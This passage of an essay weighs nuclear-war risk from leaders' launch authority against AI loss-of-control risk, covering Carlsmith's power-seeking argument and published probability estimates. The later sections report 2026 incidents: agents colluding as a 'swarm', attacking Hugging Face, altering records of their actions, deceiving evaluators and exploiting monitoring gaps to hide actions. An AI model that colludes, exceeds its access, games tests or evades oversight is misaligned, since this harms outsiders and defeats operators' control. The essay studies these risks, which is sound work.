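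Subordinates caused some of the most dangerous moments. On October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States should retaliate for such an attack, but he held back. The same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on B-59 and talked the captain out of it. Other veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing, and accounts differ over whether the argument happened before or after the submarine surfaced. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the confrontation in time to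 influence it.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from warning satellites. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, reasoning that an American surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles and that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

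Petrov kept a false report of an attack from going further up the chain of command at a time when relations with Washington were very bad and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill. People often say that Petrov saved the world, but he had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation.

The danger that night came from a faulty sensor and plans that allowed a launch before enemy missiles landed, not from a leader's bad decision. Even a calm, well-informed leader could start a war by believing such a warning. In January 1995 Russian officers took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they established that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Replacing a reckless president with a prudent one would therefore remove only part of the danger,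 though leaders do choose whether to keep plans that leave so little time to check an alarm.

### The 2026 war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House justified the attack by citing signs that Iran was preparing to launch missiles. Pentagon officials then told congressional staff that Iran had not planned to strike American forces unless Israel attacked first, according to CNN reporting relayed in Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump’s Attack On Iran* (2026).

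The administration's other argument concerned a future Iranian bomb. In Roll Call's *Trump officials outline why they decided to bomb Iran* (2026), unnamed officials say that Iran's negotiators stalled, concealed their aims and insisted on keeping what Iran would need for a weapon. The officials also believed that Iran was moving its programme underground, beyond the reach of bombs. Davenport's *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile at 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent that weapons makers want.

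Critics reply that none of this made an attack urgent. The Arms Control Association reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, saw no structured programme to build weapons. He also denied that Iran was days or weeks from a bomb. Trump's own director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment plants after American strikes in 2025. The Bulwark's opinion piece *Trump's War Psychology* infers from the lack of a normal advisory process that Trump acted because earlier military successes had thrilled him. That is possible, but it is a guess about his motives. The documented weakness is that officials gave a reason for haste that their own briefers did not support.

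Congress had not authorised the war. The War Powers Act of 1973 requires a president to obtain authorisation within 60 days or begin to withdraw. On April 30 the Senate voted down a measure to stop the fighting, with only two Republicans in favour. The next day, as the deadline arrived, Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because nobody had exchanged fire since April 7. Everett (2026) reports in *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* that the administration planned to restart the 60-day count if fighting resumed.

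On June 23 the Senate joined the House in voting to end the conflict, the first time both chambers had done so, according to Murray (2026) in *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*. The vote came 115 days after the first strikes. Trump had already announced an agreement with Iran in mid-June, but even Republicans asked for more information about it, according to WTOP News' *Trump’s Iran deal greeted with skepticism and scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither the agreement nor the votes brought lasting peace. American forces struck Iranian territory in late July and again at the end of August, according to Kommersant's *Трамп исключил возможность использования ядерного оружия против Ирана* (2026), and Iran said it had attacked American bases in return.

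### Trump's threats and denials

On April 7 Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran made a deal and reopened the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. He had threatened power stations, bridges and desalination plants, according to The Whistler's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Strike On Iran Despite Previous Threats* (2026), but many people took his words as a nuclear threat. Vice President JD Vance added to the alarm when he mentioned tools that the United States had not yet decided to use. IBTimes UK's *'He Calls Me All the Time'* reports that the White House mocked the idea that Vance meant nuclear weapons, and that the commentator Tucker Carlson urged officials to resign rather than carry out a launch order. Hours after his threat, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire.

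He has since denied several times that he would use nuclear weapons. On April 23 he told reporters that he had no reason to use one, because conventional attacks had already decimated Iran, and that nobody should ever be allowed to. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump dismisses possibility of using nuclear weapon against Iran* reports that at the end of August he called the question stupid, since he had already defeated Iran. Political Wire's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons, Ground Troops in Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying in October, "I wouldn't use nuclear. We don't have to." The April statement also appeals to principle, but none of the three binds him, and all of them depend at least partly on his seeing no need for nuclear weapons, which could change. News Ghana's *Trump Rules Out Nuclear Weapons in Iran War, Citing Conventional Gains* (2026) mentions both his denial and the long-standing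 American refusal to promise never to strike first.

On November 1 Carlson claimed on X, citing unnamed informants, that Trump might decide within days to use a nuclear weapon on Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex in central Iran. He said that Netanyahu was pressing for the strike and that no ordinary bomb could reach the tunnels. He also alleged that the administration had quietly changed its nuclear doctrine to make first use easier, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Admin Rewrote Nuclear Doctrine To Make First Use Easier* found no documents to support this.

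A White House official replied that Carlson had no insight into military planning, but did not explicitly rule out any option. On November 2, Trump said he was not considering renewed strikes after the next day's midterm elections. By November 4, he was saying there was no immediate plan to strike Iran at all, according to IBTimes UK's *Tucker Carlson Says Netanyahu Is Pushing Trump to Nuke Iran* (2026). The same article cites satellite analysis from September that could not confirm or refute claims that Iran had moved enrichment machines into the mountain. No public evidence shows that anyone has planned or authorised a nuclear strike.

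Specialists mostly considered an American nuclear strike on Iran unlikely. Gary Samore, a professor at Brandeis University, has called it "extremely unlikely", according to IBTimes UK's *White House Won't Rule Out Any Option*. Altman (2026), in *A Nuclear Strike On Iran?*, calls the idea absurd. Squassoni (2026), in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War*, considers the April threats empty because using nuclear weapons would serve no strategic or tactical purpose. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but they are weaker if the leader does not weigh costs and benefits.

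### How pressure could distort a leader's judgement

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Rose McDermott, a political scientist, doubt that leaders can be relied on to weigh nuclear costs and benefits well. In *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, May 2026), they argue that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an unwise use of nuclear weapons. One mechanism they describe is virtuous violence. According to a passage quoted on the blog interfluidity, violence can come to feel righteous when people see it as protecting their own side and ending chaos, and they then lose sight of the humanity of those they attack.

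Their research with others also covers the affect heuristic and psychic numbing. Under the affect heuristic, people judge risks and benefits by their immediate feelings, such as fear or anger. Psychic numbing means that feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. As a purely hypothetical example, if the emotional impact of deaths were proportional to the square root of their number, two million deaths would have about 4.5 times the impact of 100,000 (√20 ≈ 4.5), although they are 20 times as many.

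In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on 2,957 American adults in late 2024. Participants read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win. They could let it continue, losing a stated number of American troops, or end it with a nuclear strike on a city. Different groups read different death tolls.

The share of participants who chose a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 13.8 percent when the article mentioned no American deaths to 50 percent when it projected 40,000. For a strike that would kill two million, the share rose from 14.8 to 35.9 percent. When American losses were low, the twentyfold difference in Iranian deaths barely affected the answers, which is consistent with psychic numbing. More than a fifth of participants preferred a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

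Slovic and colleagues also measured punitiveness by asking, for example, about the death penalty and whether some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive participants were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a strike. Differences in punitiveness accounted for most of the gap between the parties. Among highly punitive participants, 46.9 percent of Republicans and 46.7 percent of Democrats chose the smaller strike. If presidents resemble citizens in this respect, the risk of a nuclear strike depends heavily on who holds sole authority to order one.

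The choice of options also affected support for a nuclear strike. Slovic and colleagues first showed some participants only the strike that would kill two million. When they added the strike that would kill 100,000, more of these participants favoured using a nuclear weapon, presumably because the smaller strike now looked like a compromise. Among people who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one only raised total support from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. A president choosing from prepared options could face a similar comparison.

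These answers are weak evidence of what a president would do. The participants were members of the public who earned a small fee, had no advisers and knew that nobody would die. A majority still rejected the strike in all but one version of the survey. Presidents have more information and far more to lose, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, despite wars in Korea and Vietnam in which tens of thousands of Americans died. Judging a president's psychology from his public behaviour is also unreliable. In the real war with Iran, Trump followed his worst threat with a ceasefire, which is some evidence that he would not use a nuclear weapon.

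The research also covers leaders other than Trump. In a 2023 talk, *Vladimir Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Slovic and McDermott examined the same problem in Russia's president. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, worries about newer nuclear states with personal rule, where institutions and public opinion restrain the leader less. She names four biases. Overconfidence and the illusion of validity make people trust their own judgement too much. The planning fallacy makes them underestimate how long a task will take. The prominence effect makes them decide by a single consideration, such as national security, at the expense of everything else.

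### Whether a first use would escalate

A nuclear attack on Iran would be an atrocity, but it would not by itself be a global catastrophe. The worse outcome in the survey is two million deaths, while a global catastrophe requires 800 million. Carlson greatly overstated the risk when he wrote that a first strike would make a third world war inevitable. Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Russia and China would have to risk their own destruction to retaliate on its behalf.

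The danger is greater when both sides have nuclear weapons. Suppose that Russia, losing a war, exploded one small nuclear weapon over a battlefield to frighten its enemies into stopping. NATO might respond with conventional strikes on the bases involved. Russian commanders could take these as the start of an attack on their whole arsenal, and each side would then have a reason to launch its missiles before losing them. A general war could start this way even if nobody wanted one. The first step has some basis in fact, because Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* finds that these threats contributed to some Western hesitation over arming Ukraine.

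The best objection to the fourth premise is that leaders could stop at any step and would have an overwhelming reason to. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. But no nuclear-armed state has ever used a nuclear weapon against another, so nobody knows whether leaders would hold back after the first strike. The fourth premise claims only that escalation could happen, which is hard to deny, though how likely it is remains much less certain.

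### A bill to require Congress's consent

In September 2016, while Barack Obama was president, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, introduced a bill to limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike. It would bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised such a strike. The president could still retaliate alone after determining that an enemy had launched a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally. Markey and Lieu have reintroduced the bill several times, but it has never become law.

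Its supporters argue that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that starting a nuclear war is the gravest way to start one. A first strike is not a response to incoming missiles, so the usual argument that the president must be able to act quickly is weaker. The Iran war supports their concern, since both chambers took almost four months to vote to end a war they had never authorised.

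Opponents believe the bill would make war more likely. The United States has promised to defend allies such as Japan and South Korea, and the possibility of a nuclear response may deter an enemy from attacking them with conventional or biological weapons. If allies stopped trusting that promise, they might build their own nuclear weapons. A president with evidence that an enemy was about to launch might also have to wait while Congress debated, and the debate would warn the enemy. Some lawyers also argue that Congress cannot tell a commander-in-chief which weapons to use in a war.

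The argument about allies is the most serious, but it holds only if an enemy now believes the president would strike first on an ally's behalf. The bill also would not stop a president from ordering a retaliation in response to a false alarm like the one Petrov received, because the president decides whether an enemy has launched.

Other proposals would not involve Congress. In 2018, the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested that the defence secretary should certify that a first-strike order is genuine and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin would require at least one other person to agree to any nuclear use and would remove the option of launching on a warning alone.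 A second person could block a reckless order within minutes, but presidents can choose compliant defence secretaries.

In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose a smaller change, which is to list "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the president's strike options. They report that in experiments, many people choose not to launch when the list includes that option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it doesn't. The change would cost almost nothing and take no power from the president, so the usual arguments against limiting sole authority do not apply.

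## How AI systems could come to cause a catastrophe

People who fear loss of control over AI worry that a system will keep pursuing an aim after its operators want it to stop, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody orders its use. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident. A capable AI system with the wrong aims might work against the people trying to contain the damage, while fallout is hard to clean up but does not work against them.

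Carlsmith sets out the argument in six premises, which reduce to four:

1. AI systems will outperform the best people at some set of tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, hacking, strategy or persuasion.
2. They will pursue aims over long periods, making plans and carrying them out.
3. Some of these aims will be misaligned, in ways that give the systems a reason to seek power over people.
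4. People will fail to correct them in time.

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any aim. Suppose an AI system manages an investment fund and aims only to raise the fund's value. More money, computers and influence over regulators would all help, and a shutdown would end its progress. The system would therefore have a reason to gather power and avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it either aim and it is not hostile to anyone.

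Such systems could cause an existential catastrophe without killing many people, if they permanently took away everyone's power to shape the future. Carlsmith thinks they could also kill on a huge scale if people were in their way, by using weapons or by damaging food, water and air.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent (0.8^4).

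### Superhuman ability

Human brains have physical limits that computers lack. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles in the same time, and that people can copy software but not brains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", are the best-known critics of this premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, summarises their case. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they expect AI to transform society slowly because it takes time for companies to turn new methods into products and for organisations to adopt them. They also distinguish ability from power, since a brilliant adviser without money or authority may change very little.

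Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only that AI systems outperform the best people at some set of tasks that bring power, so it is not refuted by the objection that intelligence has no single scale. A better objection is that ability is not the same as power, but people who want results from an AI system have a reason to give it access to their email, money and computers. Slow adoption would make a catastrophe less likely in the next few years but would not rule one out later.

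### Long-term aims

Many useful systems do not need aims of their own. A translation program does not plan anything, and a company might automate even its chief executive's work without building any one system that has aims of its own. In Carlsmith's example, one program predicts earnings, another drafts plans, a third checks whether people would judge a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides up the work. He also warns that people have often been wrong to assume that AI would need the same abilities humans use to do a task.

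He replies that the four programs together still plan towards higher earnings. Companies would also save time by removing the people who check the work between one program and the next. Events since 2021 support his view, as the leading AI companies now sell agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But most agents work on a task for hours or days, so they are only partial evidence that future systems will pursue aims for years.

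### Misaligned aims

Developers cannot write down everything they value, so they reward a system for something that roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. The system stood the red brick on its side instead. A system can also learn an aim that works only where it was trained. When keys were plentiful, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

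Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts these examples but denies that they support the argument. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires systems that would permanently disempower humanity to achieve their aims. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, the usefulness of power to a system does not show that the system would do anything to get it.

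Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence. He models an agent that chooses whatever leads to the best expected outcome by its own ranking. To represent ignorance of the agent's aims, he treats the ranking as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Suppose one option leads to a single fixed outcome, and another lets the agent choose among n different outcomes. The agent will prefer the second option if its favourite of all n + 1 outcomes is among those n. The chance of this is

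n / (n + 1),

which is 50 percent when n is 1 and 99 percent when n is 99. Most possible aims therefore favour having more options.

But if two options each let an agent choose among five outcomes, and the two sets of outcomes don't overlap, neither option gives the agent more power than the other, and nobody can predict which it will choose without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that such cases are unavoidable, which limits what the theory can predict. The theory predicts more about an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is useful for every goal.

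Tarsney does not defend the whole argument, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. Developers do not choose a system's aims at random. Thorstad adds that language models learn a lot about morality from human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system may answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently when carrying out a task.

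*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the further objection that a system may gain more from specialising in its own task than from gathering power. It grants that such objections have some merit but concludes that the argument at least deserves to be taken seriously. This conclusion seems right. Thorstad shows that nobody has established the third premise, but his reasons for doubting it depend on future systems absorbing human values as well as learning to describe them.

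### Failure to correct

Companies have strong reasons to avoid releasing dangerous systems. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that might kill their cat, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion in direct costs. Weak systems would probably misbehave first, while people could still stop them. Carlsmith calls these early failures warning shots. They could lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer nuclear power stations.

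AI's physical dependence on people is also an obstacle to a takeover. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and buildings. They think a superintelligent system would recognise this and preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. A system could do without people only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories. Building such an automated supply chain would take a long time, and people could intervene at each stage.

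Carlsmith gives several reasons why warning shots may not be enough. If developers penalise a system for the lies they catch, it may learn to tell lies they cannot catch. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which actions people would notice, so fewer visible failures could mean either that the systems had become safer or that they had become better at hiding them. Some companies would also carry on despite the warnings, for profit or to keep up with a rival.

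He illustrates the pressure with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, engineered to be more intelligent than people. Scientists at first keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory, but then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine quickly. Later they can help someone win an election or a war. Even people who know the danger would find it hard to refuse their help, and anyone who refused it would lose to those who accepted.

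AI systems' dependence on human labour makes sudden human extinction less likely, but a system that needs workers could still pay, persuade or threaten them. It could disempower people without killing them. Carlsmith thinks people might well correct misaligned systems in time, so even he treats the fourth premise only as a serious possibility.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Writing in 2021, Carlsmith could not point to an AI system that carried out long projects on its own. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, has since tracked progress in this ability. It records how long skilled people take to complete various tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon.

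METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes 50 percent of the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it had doubled about every five months. METR later put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, within a year.

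The trend is real, but the latest figures are rough. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent results by up to 20 percent. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers a computer can mark, unlike running a company or winning over a hostile official.

A 50 percent success rate on each task is also too low for a long plan. A plan that required five such tasks in a row, with no second attempts, would succeed about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). But agents can often try again, and hundreds of them can work on a problem at once.

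### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of many AI agents. Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, drawing on the magazine Science Focus, reports that 1,206 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week. They began to call themselves "the collective" or "the swarm". About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers. They reached private data, then tried to alter the records of their actions.

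The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents had stolen information to do well in the test and had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either explanation, their behaviour was misaligned, because OpenAI wanted to measure their skill and did not want them to attack a real company.

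Russell calls this a significant loss of control. It was at most temporary, because OpenAI contained the agents after it noticed them. It is more worrying that OpenAI took several days to notice them.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September, all from tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a stranger's personal information. Another mistook a real business for the fictional target of its test, downloaded the business's user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth published a harmful software package that real systems installed.

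Other cases involved governments. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found developers' access keys for a Department of Education website, though they gathered only public information. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked. The evaluation group Transluce believes OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Denar mentions a report that an agent reached non-public data from Australia's health programme, Medicare, in June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a forensic investigation.

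OpenAI did not always disclose such incidents promptly. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not made public (MacDonald, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, 2026). By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

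In August the UK AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Hindustan Times reports 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and says the models were prone to deceiving people to get results. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the month to August 7, more than in any earlier month. Some of this increase may be due to more people looking for incidents.

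On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and the incident caused no harm. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions. If so, misalignment can arise from training intended to make a model safer.

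Some critics think the phrase "going rogue" misdescribes what these agents did. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism. An article from the University of Sydney blames the Hugging Face attack on a gross failure of security at OpenAI, whose models were simply optimising for the test they had been given. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the argument for loss of control doesn't require malice or consciousness. A system that harms outsiders because it is optimising for a test score is a small example of what Carlsmith describes.

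### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI halted training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. Condon reports that it announced the second halt hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. The Straits Times reports a more direct cause, that a research model had gained limited internet access that month. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, without internet access, after teams of agents searched its defences for weaknesses.

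On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported that an earlier review had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

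These decisions count against the fourth premise, because a company under heavy commercial pressure gave up time and probably revenue to correct a fault. But the September halt lasted less than a week, a much smaller sacrifice than OpenAI would face if it could not fix the fault and a rival was about to overtake it. The fault also gives some support to the third premise, since it appeared in one of the company's newest models after months of work on such faults.

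### Reasons to think the danger is not near

Developers have generally judged their existing models unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 contributing substantially to one. METR reviewed the report and agreed. Hubinger takes a similar view of current models. Anthropic has an interest in judging the risk low, and its report predates the incidents of 2026, but none of those incidents came close to killing people on a large scale.

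AI systems also do not yet improve themselves without people. If they did, each generation could build a better successor, and people might have only months to notice and correct a fault. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", but people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

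An independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. Agents were given the questions behind two unpublished research papers and did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that judging which research is worth doing, and whether it has succeeded, is harder for AI than writing the code. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on AI improving itself, but without self-improvement people would probably have more time to respond to warnings.

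Richards and colleagues, whose group includes a Google vice president, consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. They compare the fear of it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however improbable, would be infinitely bad. They are right that a terrible outcome does not make a negligible probability worth acting on. But the comparison holds only if the probability is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

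After a 2023 statement on AI and extinction, they also argued that most AI researchers did not really believe in the danger, because the researchers kept working and did not want governments to control their field as tightly as nuclear technology. That inference looks weaker now that Hubinger has given his estimate in public and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for a slower pace. People also sometimes continue work they believe is dangerous because they expect others to do it less carefully.

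### A long record and a forecast

Several political leaders have killed tens of millions of people, so no theory is needed to show that this can happen. Historians can examine these leaders' decisions, compare the leaders with their successors and argue about what a better leader would have done. No leader has caused human extinction, but for most of history none had the means to do so. Leaders have had large nuclear arsenals for only about seventy years, and nearly all of what people know about a nuclear war between great powers comes from models, exercises and near misses.

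The argument about AI depends much more on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the evidence concerning but inconclusive, partly because there was no public example of an AI system seeking power through misaligned aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to such an example than anything available then. They acted together, took resources they hadn't been given and tried to hide it. But they were trying to get a test result, and in no disclosed incident have agents kept control of anything important after their operators set out to remove them.

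## Which is more likely and which would be worse

No great powers have fought a nuclear war and no AI has taken over, so every published probability for these dangers is a matter of judgement. Researchers have collected such judgements several times since 2020, but they asked different people about outcomes of differing severity over different periods, so few of the figures are directly comparable.

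### The published estimates

The best-known comparison comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years was about 1 in 6. AI made up most of this risk, at 1 in 10. He put nuclear war at only about 1 in 1,000 and engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, according to a table in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Ord's figures include the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, though some later accounts, including *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), present them as chances of extinction.

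Ord's figure for nuclear war is low mainly because he expected survivors to recover. He considered separately how a great-power war would make other disasters more likely. ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat* compares his 10 percent for AI with about 6 percent for everything else. In it, the AI safety researcher Ryan Carey explains the gap by pointing out that natural disasters would have ended humanity long ago if they were likely to. Humanity's long survival is a good reason to expect little danger from volcanoes, but it is no evidence about nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945.

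In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

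The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, with median estimates of 4 percent for nuclear war and 2.1 percent for AI. They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38 percent compared with 0.07 percent for nuclear war. The specialists ranked AI as the likelier cause of both. However, the specialists' AI figures came from AI specialists and their nuclear figures from nuclear specialists, so the comparison partly reflects how worried each profession is about its own subject.

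Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about a smaller outcome, nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert gave it a 5 percent chance, the median superforecaster 1 percent, and a sample of the American public 10 percent. The experts thought a war between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, including those between India and Pakistan and between China and the United States.

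The Forecasting Research Institute's latest figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI every few months. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

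AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers, who answered in December 2024, gave a median chance of 10 percent, and a mean of 18.3 percent, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter put the chance at 25 percent or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 percent among 2,778 researchers surveyed a year earlier.

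On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was about 5 percent in March 2026. AI accounted for about 3 percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*.

| Study and date | People asked | Outcome | Time span | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Ord himself | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 0.1% | 10% |
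| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 4% | 2.1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists | Over a tenth of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 8% | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.07% | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Specialists | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.55% | 3% |
| Nuclear study, 2024 | Nuclear experts | At least 10 million die | Before 2045 | 5% | Not asked |
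| Nuclear study, 2024 | Superforecasters | At least 10 million die | Before 2045 | 1% | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No end date | Not asked | 10% |
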